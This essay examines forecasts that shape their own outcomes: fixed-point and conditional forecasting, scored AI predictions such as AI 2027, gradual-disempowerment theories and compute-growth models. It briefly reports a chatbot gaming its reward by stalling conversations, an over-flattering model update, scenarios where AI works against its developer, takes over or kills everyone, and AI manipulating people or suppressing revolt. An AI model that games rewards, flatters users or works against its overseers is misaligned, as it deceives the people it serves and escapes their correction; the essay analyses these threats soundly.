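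Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. People expect somebody to act, so a warning may not alarm them much, and a speaker who wants action has a reason to predict the disaster instead. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later post that builds on Schubert's, describes climate scientists in this position. They tend to be more cautious in scientific papers than in the popular media, and they worry that a forecast that allowed for society's response would weaken that response.

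One reader replied to Schubert by listing disasters that people failed to prevent. In 1914 diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War. In 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union while it was still fighting Britain, although its generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats but left many seats empty. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders took large risks because they assumed the authorities knew how to prevent a severe recession.

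Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people act in time more often than forecasters expect, not that they always do. The replies do show that people also make the opposite mistake, as traders did in 2008 when they trusted the authorities too much. Another reader pointed out that finding out which mistake is more common would require checking a representative sample of predicted disasters. Even then, an avoided disaster would not prove that people had responded well. A third reader noted that the Cold War ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed, which is not a good example of people foreseeing a disaster and finding a way to avoid it.

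The exchange led Schubert to add conditions under which people are more likely to sleepwalk:

- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- People cannot easily see it coming, as in 2008.
- Voters can see it but care more about immediate problems.
- Conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation.
- The problem is technically harder than it first looked.

He guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between disasters that meet these conditions and those that don't. If so, they sometimes expect too much action, but more often too little.

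The Covid-19 pandemic provided evidence for both sides. On 9 March 2020, an economist friend of Schubert's expected drastic measures to keep deaths fairly low in most rich countries. Some people who study disasters concluded that they had underestimated strong, late reactions, though one of them admitted that he had said so clearly only in April, when much of the evidence was already available. But most Western governments reacted weeks after the outbreak in China became public, and the pandemic killed millions of people. Forecasters were wrong if they assumed either that governments would do nothing or that they would act early enough to prevent a disaster.

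How much a late reaction can achieve also depends on how contagious the disease is. For the epidemic to shrink, people have to prevent more than half of new infections if each infected person would otherwise infect two others, and more than seven eighths if each would infect eight.

### How a published forecast can remain correct

Two papers showed in 1954 that a published forecast can be right even if people respond to it. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about market prices. Their results contradicted the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), argued in 1928 that people's responses make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible.

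Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability p of a disaster, and R(p) is the true probability once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if

R(p) = p

A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the true probability is at least as high as a published forecast of 0 and at most as high as a published forecast of 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump, the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1, called a fixed point. The 1954 papers used a more general theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers several connected forecasts at once.

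For example, imagine that people take more precautions the higher the published probability is, so that R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

| Published probability | True probability after people react |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose a harmful event has a probability of 0.6 if no forecast is published, and people respond to a forecast with precautions that lower the risk by half the published probability. Publishing 0.6 would make the forecast wrong, because precautions would cut the risk to 0.3. The correct forecast is 0.4, the solution to p = 0.6 − 0.5p.

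Palacio-Vera points out that to do this the forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe her, and that she may never learn it. If people reacted only half as strongly, R(p) would be 0.6 − 0.25p and the correct forecast would be 0.48. Pollsters face this problem when some voters switch to the leading party (the bandwagon effect) and others to the trailing party (the underdog effect). Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is, according to Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. In some realistic settings, a correct forecast may not even exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that this can happen in otherwise well-behaved model economies unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

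### Abrupt responses

People often act on a forecast only when it crosses a threshold. A school might give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level, and a government might declare an emergency only when its advisers consider a risk serious enough.

Suppose people act only if the published forecast of a risk is at least 0.3, and their action cuts the risk from 0.5 to 0.1. No published forecast can then be correct, because the risk stays at 0.5 if the forecast is below 0.3 and falls to 0.1 if it is 0.3 or higher.

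Perdomo shows that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing the forecast at random. In this example, she could publish 0.29 about half the time and 0.30 otherwise. People would act in about half the cases, so the average risk and the average forecast would both be close to 0.3. Perdomo also proves that a computer can learn such a strategy from experience, however abruptly people respond. But each individual forecast would be badly wrong, and the computer needs many similar cases to learn from. The method could therefore suit a school with thousands of pupils, but it would be little use for a disaster that can happen only once.

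An abrupt response can also make two different forecasts correct. Suppose Merton's depositors withdraw their money whenever the published chance of failure is at least 0.3, and the withdrawals raise that chance from 0.05 to 0.9. A forecast of 0.05 is correct because the depositors stay calm, and a forecast of 0.9 is correct because it causes a run. A forecaster who aims only for accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer the forecast that avoids the run.

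### Accurate forecasts and good outcomes

Computer scientists study the same problem because companies and governments use predictive software to make decisions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

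Organisations usually deal with such shifts by updating their predictions on new data. In the gradual example above, a forecaster who starts at 0.6 sees a true risk of 0.3, so she publishes 0.3 next. People then relax, and the risk rises to 0.45. Her next forecasts are 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125, each half as far from 0.4 as the one before. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction stable if updating no longer changes it, which happens here at 0.4.

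Updating works here because people's response is smaller than the change in the forecast that caused it. If R(p) were 0.8 − p, the correct forecast would still be 0.4, but a forecaster who started at 0.6 would alternate between 0.6 and 0.2 for ever. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this for predictive models. Repeated updating settles if small changes to the model have small enough effects on people's behaviour, and if the formula that penalises the model's errors is suitably smooth and strongly curved. If any of these conditions fails, updating may never settle.

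A stable forecast isn't necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast optimal if it scores best in the world it helps to create, so which forecast is optimal depends on what is being scored. A common score for probabilities is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a disaster as 1 and no disaster as 0, with lower scores being better.

| Forecast in the gradual example | True risk | Expected squared error | What it is best for |
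|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.240 | Telling the truth |
| 0.425 | 0.3875 | 0.239 | Getting the best score |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.900 | Preventing the disaster |

The forecaster gets a better score by exaggerating a little, because lowering the risk further below one half also makes the outcome easier to predict. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* discusses this problem for AI systems that make forecasts. The gain is tiny here, but Perdomo describes a case in which it is much larger. In that case, the true probability is always one percentage point closer to one half than the forecast. The only calibrated strategy is to publish numbers close to 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of about 0.25. A forecaster who publishes 0 or 1 is off by one point, but her expected squared error is 0.01.

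The last row of the table shows why people who fear a disaster are tempted to exaggerate. Announcing that the disaster is certain reduces the risk to 0.1, the lowest possible level, though this makes the forecast wrong. An honest forecast of 0.4 leaves the risk four times as high. The temptation is weaker for forecasters who will have to make other forecasts later, because people who have heard false alarms respond less. If their response fell by more than 60%, announcing certain disaster would leave the risk above 0.4. Exaggeration can also lead people to spend money on precautions when they need it more elsewhere. False reassurance is worse still in this example, since a forecast of 0 leaves the risk at 0.6.

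### Required steps and alternative routes

So far the example has treated the risk as a single number that people can raise or lower. How easily they can do so depends on how many ways the event can happen. Suppose a technology requires five independent steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Now suppose instead that there are five independent routes to the technology, and any one is enough. Even if each route has only a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67.

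The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists often find a weak point in one design and conclude that nobody will achieve the goal, as if that design were the only way to reach it. A critic could have said correctly that the Wright brothers' methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but people only needed some way to fly. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of producing bomb material at the same time, because only one had to work. Gwern accepts that some technologies depend on a single difficult step or would break a law of physics. He advises forecasters to ask how many ways there are to do each part of the job, and whether any part has only one.

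This is good advice about technical obstacles, which usually affect one design at a time. But a law or scandal can block several designs at once. The FAA's speed limit applied to quiet supersonic aircraft as well as loud ones, and Italian voters rejected every type of reactor together. Gwern expects progress in building human genomes from scratch because there are many methods of joining the pieces of DNA. But using such a genome to have a child means starting a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo, and where that is illegal, the ban applies whichever method was used.

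The next table shows how much this matters. Each of the five routes still has a 20% chance overall, but a single event could now close all of them.

| Chance that one event closes every route | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 20% |

In the 30% row, each route must have a 29% chance (0.2 ÷ 0.7) of succeeding if nothing closes them all. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 81%, and multiplying that by the 70% chance that nothing closes them all gives 57%. In the last row, the routes succeed or fail together, so five routes have the same chance as one. Routes in different countries are harder to close all at once, because a law in one country does not bind the others.

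The same reasoning applies to disasters. If a disaster needs five things to go wrong, people can prevent it by stopping any one of them, but if it can happen in five separate ways, they have to block all five or find a measure that works against several at once. Forecasters who expect society to respond successfully should therefore say which case they have in mind.

### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster can avoid defeating her own forecast by making it conditional, as *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends. In the threshold example, no single number was correct, but she could publish a risk of 0.5 if people do nothing and 0.1 if they act. If people then act, the 0.5 is still correct as the risk they would have faced otherwise, so she can warn them without predicting a disaster she expects them to prevent.

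Conditional forecasts also reveal why people disagree. One expert may put the risk at 45% because she expects governments to do almost nothing, while another puts it at 15% because he expects strong action. They may agree entirely about what would happen in each case. To get from conditional forecasts to an overall one, they still have to estimate how likely people are to act:

overall risk = (risk if people act × chance that they act) + (risk if they don't × chance that they don't)

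In the threshold example, the risk is 0.1 if people act and 0.5 if they don't. If there is a 90% chance that they will act, the overall risk is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.14. Publishing this result can change the chance that people act, and therefore the overall risk, but not the two conditional risks.

Readers can also misunderstand a conditional forecast when the condition is a sign of danger. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be very dangerous or only slightly dangerous, and a strict law would cut the risk of disaster by 40% in either case. Governments see some of the evidence about how dangerous it is, so they are more likely to pass the law if the technology is very dangerous.

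| | Very dangerous | Slightly dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments pass the law | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of disaster without the law | 50% | 5% |
| Risk of disaster with the law | 30% | 3% |

If governments pass the law, there is an 80% chance that the technology is very dangerous, so the risk of disaster is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 25%. If they do not, that chance is 20%, so the risk is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, and the law lowers the risk whether or not the technology is very dangerous. But governments are more likely to pass the law if the technology is very dangerous, so a reader who compared the two forecasts would think that the law nearly doubled the risk. Similarly, houses with a fire engine outside are more likely to burn down than houses without one.

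To guide a decision, a forecaster has to estimate what the law would change if the danger stayed the same. She can give a separate forecast for each level of danger, as in the table, but she then has to define those levels clearly enough for others to recognise them. Her forecasts will also be hard to check, because nobody will observe what would have happened if governments had made the opposite choice about the law.

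## How AI forecasts have treated society's response

Several prominent AI forecasts make no estimate of how people will respond, or reduce the response to one event late in the story.

### How well earlier forecasts did

The research firm Arb checked the predictions of futurists, including the novelist Isaac Asimov. It marked each prediction for correctness, from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right), and for difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on). It then multiplied the two marks, which rewards risky predictions. A safe prediction that comes true earns 2 points, while a very bold one that is half right earns 5.

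*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Spicer, 2025) reports that Asimov's predictions averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for the combined score. Someone who got everything half right would average 1 for correctness. But Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, and his score does not separate predictions about machines from predictions about people.

A survey about AI progress in 2025 allows a small comparison, over a much shorter period, between forecasts of capability and forecasts of revenue. Its respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). The forecasts were much further off for revenue,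 which depends on customers as well as the model, than for the test score, which depends only on the model.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores. Some short-range forecasts may therefore partly reflect beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive.

### Kokotajlo's history of the years to 2026

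In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), written more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a detailed history of the next five years. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and later worked at OpenAI. He wrote the events of 2022 first, assumed they had all happened, then wrote 2023, and so on. This method forces an author to think about intermediate stages, because each year starts with the products and opinions of the year before. He expected the real world to depart from his story quickly.

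Spicer scored 35 predictions from the essay's first three years, using Arb's scale.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Spicer gives Kokotajlo's predictions an average correctness of 1.43, although the counts in his table imply about 1.34. Either figure is well above Asimov's, but Kokotajlo was predicting only one to three years ahead. Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. His impression was that the specific technical claims were more accurate than the ones about society.

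The main predictions up to 2026 fit that impression. The outcomes below come mostly from Spicer, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo judged his own essay.

| Technical prediction, with the essay's date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Companies turn large language models into chatbots (2022) | ChatGPT came out that November | Right |
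| The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations (2024) | xAI's Grok-2 took about 3 × 10²⁵ | Right |
| Nobody trains a substantially bigger model (2024) | Spicer counts this as a success, but Collier says some companies did | Disputed |
| Developers gain more by letting models work longer than by making them bigger (2025) | They did | Right |
| AI matches experts at the strategy game Diplomacy, and game training produces useful agents (2025) | A Diplomacy program did well in 2022, but agents came from training on maths, coding and web research | Half right |
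| AI assistants do serious economic work (2026) | They do | Right |
| Assistants play video games with their users (2026) | Processing the images costs too much | Wrong |

| Social or economic prediction, with the essay's date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China fight over chips (2024) | American export controls began in 2022 | Right, but two years late |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
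| Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly (2024) | Neither happened | Wrong |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly (2026) | Kokotajlo now puts the number in the billions | Right, but too low |
| Many people treat chatbots as friends (2026) | Users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o | Right |
| Governments pass a patchwork of rules against AI propaganda (2026) | A patchwork came, but much of it covers other subjects, such as companion chatbots and safety reports | Partly right |
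| Propaganda and censorship divide the internet into political territories (2026) | People still largely share the same platforms | Wrong |

A different selection would change the counts. Some social predictions were very good. In the essay's account of 2024, a company rewards its chatbot for long conversations, notices that the chatbot is stalling, and quickly corrects the reward. Much the same happened with OpenAI's over-flattering update in April 2025.

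Kokotajlo's biggest miss was his prediction that the internet would divide along political lines. He told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be on the political left and to be using moderation to influence debate. He expected them to use AI to do this more effectively, and their opponents to build separate services. Instead, moderation became less fashionable, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies began to support Donald Trump. Kokotajlo had included a backlash in his story but assumed that the political mood of 2021 would last. He is still unsure how much hidden influence AI has on online debate.

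The essay also underestimated how much people would like the products. It predicted that user growth would slow in 2024, and its figure for regular users in 2026 was too low. Its 2023 chapter said self-driving cars did not seem to be coming any time soon, but Waymo now runs them in many American cities. Kokotajlo cites his scepticism about these cars as evidence that he did not expect too much change in the physical world.

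Scoring a story sentence by sentence also misses whatever its author didn't think of. The essay omits authors' lawsuits over training data and voters' rejection of data centres, but it loses no points for either omission. Its score also leaves out the endpoint Kokotajlo had in mind. He later explained that the unwritten chapters would have had AI taking over in 2027, with the singularity between 2027 and 2029.

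### The role of the public in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and several co-authors used the same method for AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025). In this story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then most of its research, and superintelligence follows before the end of 2027. The aim was predictive accuracy, not advice. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on AXRP's *50* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be. Adding details makes a story less likely to be right in full, because twenty independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, have only a 12% chance of all being right.

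AI 2027 includes predictions about protest, public opinion and government. Ten thousand people demonstrate against AI in Washington in late 2026, and by October 2027 a fifth of Americans consider AI the country's most important problem. That month a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's latest model may be working against the company, and government officials respond by joining its leaders on an oversight committee. In one ending, the committee lets the work continue and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers, according to a summary by the AI Futures Project. Public anger puts pressure on the committee, but a handful of people make the decision that determines which ending occurs.

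The actual opposition in 2026 differed from the protests in *AI 2027*, whose participants fear for their jobs. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a march past the offices of three AI companies that drew up to 500 people, by the organisers' count, and another of 200 against data centres in Virginia. Far more people voted in November for local restrictions on data centres, in ballot measures that were mostly about land, water and electricity.

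The State of AI Report, an annual review that scores its own past predictions, came closer. In 2025 it forecast that local opposition to data centres would spread quickly across the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. It later gave this prediction partial credit. Candidates who had promised tough restrictions did win three governorships that November, but nobody has shown that data centres decided those races. The forecast covered only a year and could draw on disputes that had already begun.

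### What the authors' own grading covers

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, but progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
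| A leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The story's 2027 begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months. At 65% of the story's pace, those points would come after 32 and 51 months, so the events of that year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A commenter on Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, later wrote in reply to a critic that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction.

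The 65% figure measures technology and business. The grading includes no predictions about protest or public opinion, so it can't show whether the story handles them well. Its correction for slower growth also doesn't mention laws or local opposition, though both can limit how much computing power a company can build.

The AI Futures Project has since paid more attention to the public, and in January 2026 it invited readers to forecast public opinion alongside test scores and revenue. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still based its dates for automated coding on other measures. It gave the most weight to uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and also used revenue and the length of task that AI can complete.

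In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved from prediction to advice with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommended an international deal for a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, according to the AI Futures Project. If governments take the advice, *AI 2027* will become a self-defeating forecast.

### Harms that build up and people who resist

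Other writers expect people to lose control of AI gradually, without a takeover. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines two such accounts from 2025 in *Why do we need social singularity?*. In one, Jan Kulveit and colleagues call the process gradual disempowerment. In their account, companies replace workers with AI, so people lose economic influence. AI produces a growing share of culture and may manipulate the people who consume it. The state comes to rely on AI administrators, which work efficiently without much need for voters. Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse.

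The other account, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes smaller harms that pile up until society can no longer absorb a shock. These harms include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. She compares society to a frog in slowly heating water.

Engineers call a process that strengthens itself positive feedback, and one that counteracts itself negative feedback. A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker shows the first, and a thermostat shows the second. Jedlička's main objection is that both accounts contain only positive feedback. They leave out four things:

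- Interpretation: people act on what they believe. If workers blame AI for layoffs, it matters less whether AI caused them.
- Mobilisation: people who lose from AI may organise against it, and those who depend on it may organise in its defence.
- National differences: the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions, so AI will not spread at one speed or in one form.
- Conflict: people may fight over AI instead of drifting into dependence on it.

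He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are skilled professionals. Some opposition has already become violent. Nolan (2026) wrote *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* in April, after an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

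Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of revolts like the Luddites' were often short-lived, so these revolts show that a peaceful slide into disempowerment is unlikely, but not that resistance changes the outcome. Those who expect gradual disempowerment can also reply that AI may weaken the institutions through which people resist. Strikes hurt employers because they need the workers, and governments have to listen to citizens because they depend on their taxes. If AI does the work and generates the wealth, both pressures would weaken. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues also assume an AI-assisted security service could prevent a revolution.

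In a simple model, both sides could be right at different times. Let s be the share of economic and political influence that has passed from people to AI. People's reason to resist grows with s, but their power to resist is the remaining share, 1 − s. Suppose the strength of their resistance is s × (1 − s).

| Influence that has passed to AI | Strength of resistance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
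| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.09 |

Jedlička is right that resistance grows at first, but it later fades, as his opponents fear. The key question is whether it changes the course of events before it starts to fade.

People may also react to what they expect. If they resist because they believe AI will eventually hold 80% of the influence, resistance is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, when AI holds only 10% and people still hold 90%. Jedlička's own proposal is about this kind of early reaction. He uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, which would be a sudden break caused by a new kind of AI. A social singularity happens when people's reactions become strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI, how people use it or how governments control it. It could come years before the technology and could stop the technology from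 arriving.

Jedlička does not say how strong or lasting a reaction must be to count as such a break, so two people could look at 2026 and disagree about whether a social singularity had begun. The White House accord of September 2026 was explicitly about superintelligence, but it was voluntary and did not stop development. The data-centre votes changed where companies can build, but were not about superintelligence. Jedlička also admits that he has not turned his list into a method for building scenarios, though a forecaster can still use it to check whether people act at all in a scenario.

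### Slow adoption and fast-growing computing power

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing a capability takes much less time than putting it to use throughout an economy. Firms have to reorganise their work, and hospitals or banks have to satisfy safety rules first, so ordinary institutions slow adoption even without public protest. On this view, AI could matter as much as the internet, but it would spread slowly enough for society to adapt.

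Forecasts of slow AI adoption could still be right even though people took up chatbots quickly. Anyone can open a chatbot in a browser, but a hospital that lets AI choose treatments has to change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes.

*AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* have more in common than their titles suggest. In a joint article in 2025, writers from both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds a general system much stronger than today's, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree mainly about how likely it is to arrive soon. Both sides supported more transparency from AI companies, which would help outsiders notice if this were happening.

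Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, examine how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence. They discuss bottlenecks that could slow this down, but put forecasts of legal and regulatory limits outside their scope. Even so, their estimate of growth in computing power includes one factor that society can easily affect. They multiply three annual rates:

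1.5 (cheaper computing) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

Investment depends on lenders, customers and permission to build. If opposition to data centres and nervous investors stopped spending from growing, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 a year (1.5 × 3) instead of 11.25. After five years, it would have grown about 1,800-fold instead of 180,000-fold. Society's response would have left effective compute 99% below the trend, but developers would still have far more than they started with.

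Existing AI abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given task falls at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years. Restrictions on building new AI may therefore do little to stop existing AI from spreading unless they also cover its use.

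### A forecast that includes the response

A forecaster can include society's response without writing a whole story. Suppose she wants the chance that companies will be selling a new AI capability to the general public by a certain date. All the numbers here are invented:

- The chance that the capability exists by then is 80%.
- If it does, the chance that a serious incident happens before general sale is 40%.
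- After an incident, the chance that a government blocks general sale is 50%.
- Without an incident, that chance is 10%.

If the capability exists, it can reach the public in two ways. There may be an incident that does not lead to a ban, with a chance of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Or there may be no incident and no ban, with a chance of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Together these make 0.74, so the forecast is

0.8 × 0.74 = 0.59

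Someone who looked only at the technology would have said 80%.

To find out which estimate matters most, she can change each one by ten percentage points and leave the others alone.

| Estimate | Forecast if it is 10 points lower | Forecast if it is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Capability exists (80%) | 52% | 67% |
| Serious incident (40%) | 62% | 56% |
| Ban after an incident (50%) | 62% | 56% |
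| Ban without an incident (10%) | 64% | 54% |

The technical estimate has the largest effect, because without the capability there is nothing to sell. The chance of a ban without an incident has the second-largest effect, because no incident occurs in most possible futures.

But changing each number by the same amount is a fair test only if she knows them all equally well. Suppose she has good evidence about the technology and is confident that its chance is between 75% and 85%. The forecast then ranges only from 56% to 63%. If the chance of a ban after an incident could be anything from 20% to 80%, the forecast ranges from 50% to 69%, and she would learn more by studying how governments react to accidents than by running another test on the model. After Fukushima, Germany closed its reactors and China kept building new ones, which suggests that a wide range is realistic.

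It also suggests making a separate estimate for each country. Suppose the capability and the incident are the same everywhere, but three countries differ in how readily they ban the capability.

| Country | Chance of a ban after an incident | Chance of a ban without one | Chance of general sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 59% |
| Permissive | 20% | 5% | 71% |

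If the three governments decide independently once they know whether there has been an incident, there is a 77% chance that the capability is on sale in at least one country and a 31% chance that it is on sale in all three. A forecast that "AI will do this by 2030" could refer to either outcome.

Governments may also copy one another. If the moderate country bans the capability whenever the permissive one does, and the strict country bans it whenever the moderate one does, the chance of sale in at least one country falls to 71% and the chance of sale in all three rises to 40%. The strict country could matter even more if the leading developers work there, because a ban might then delay the capability and lower the 80% chance that all three countries share.
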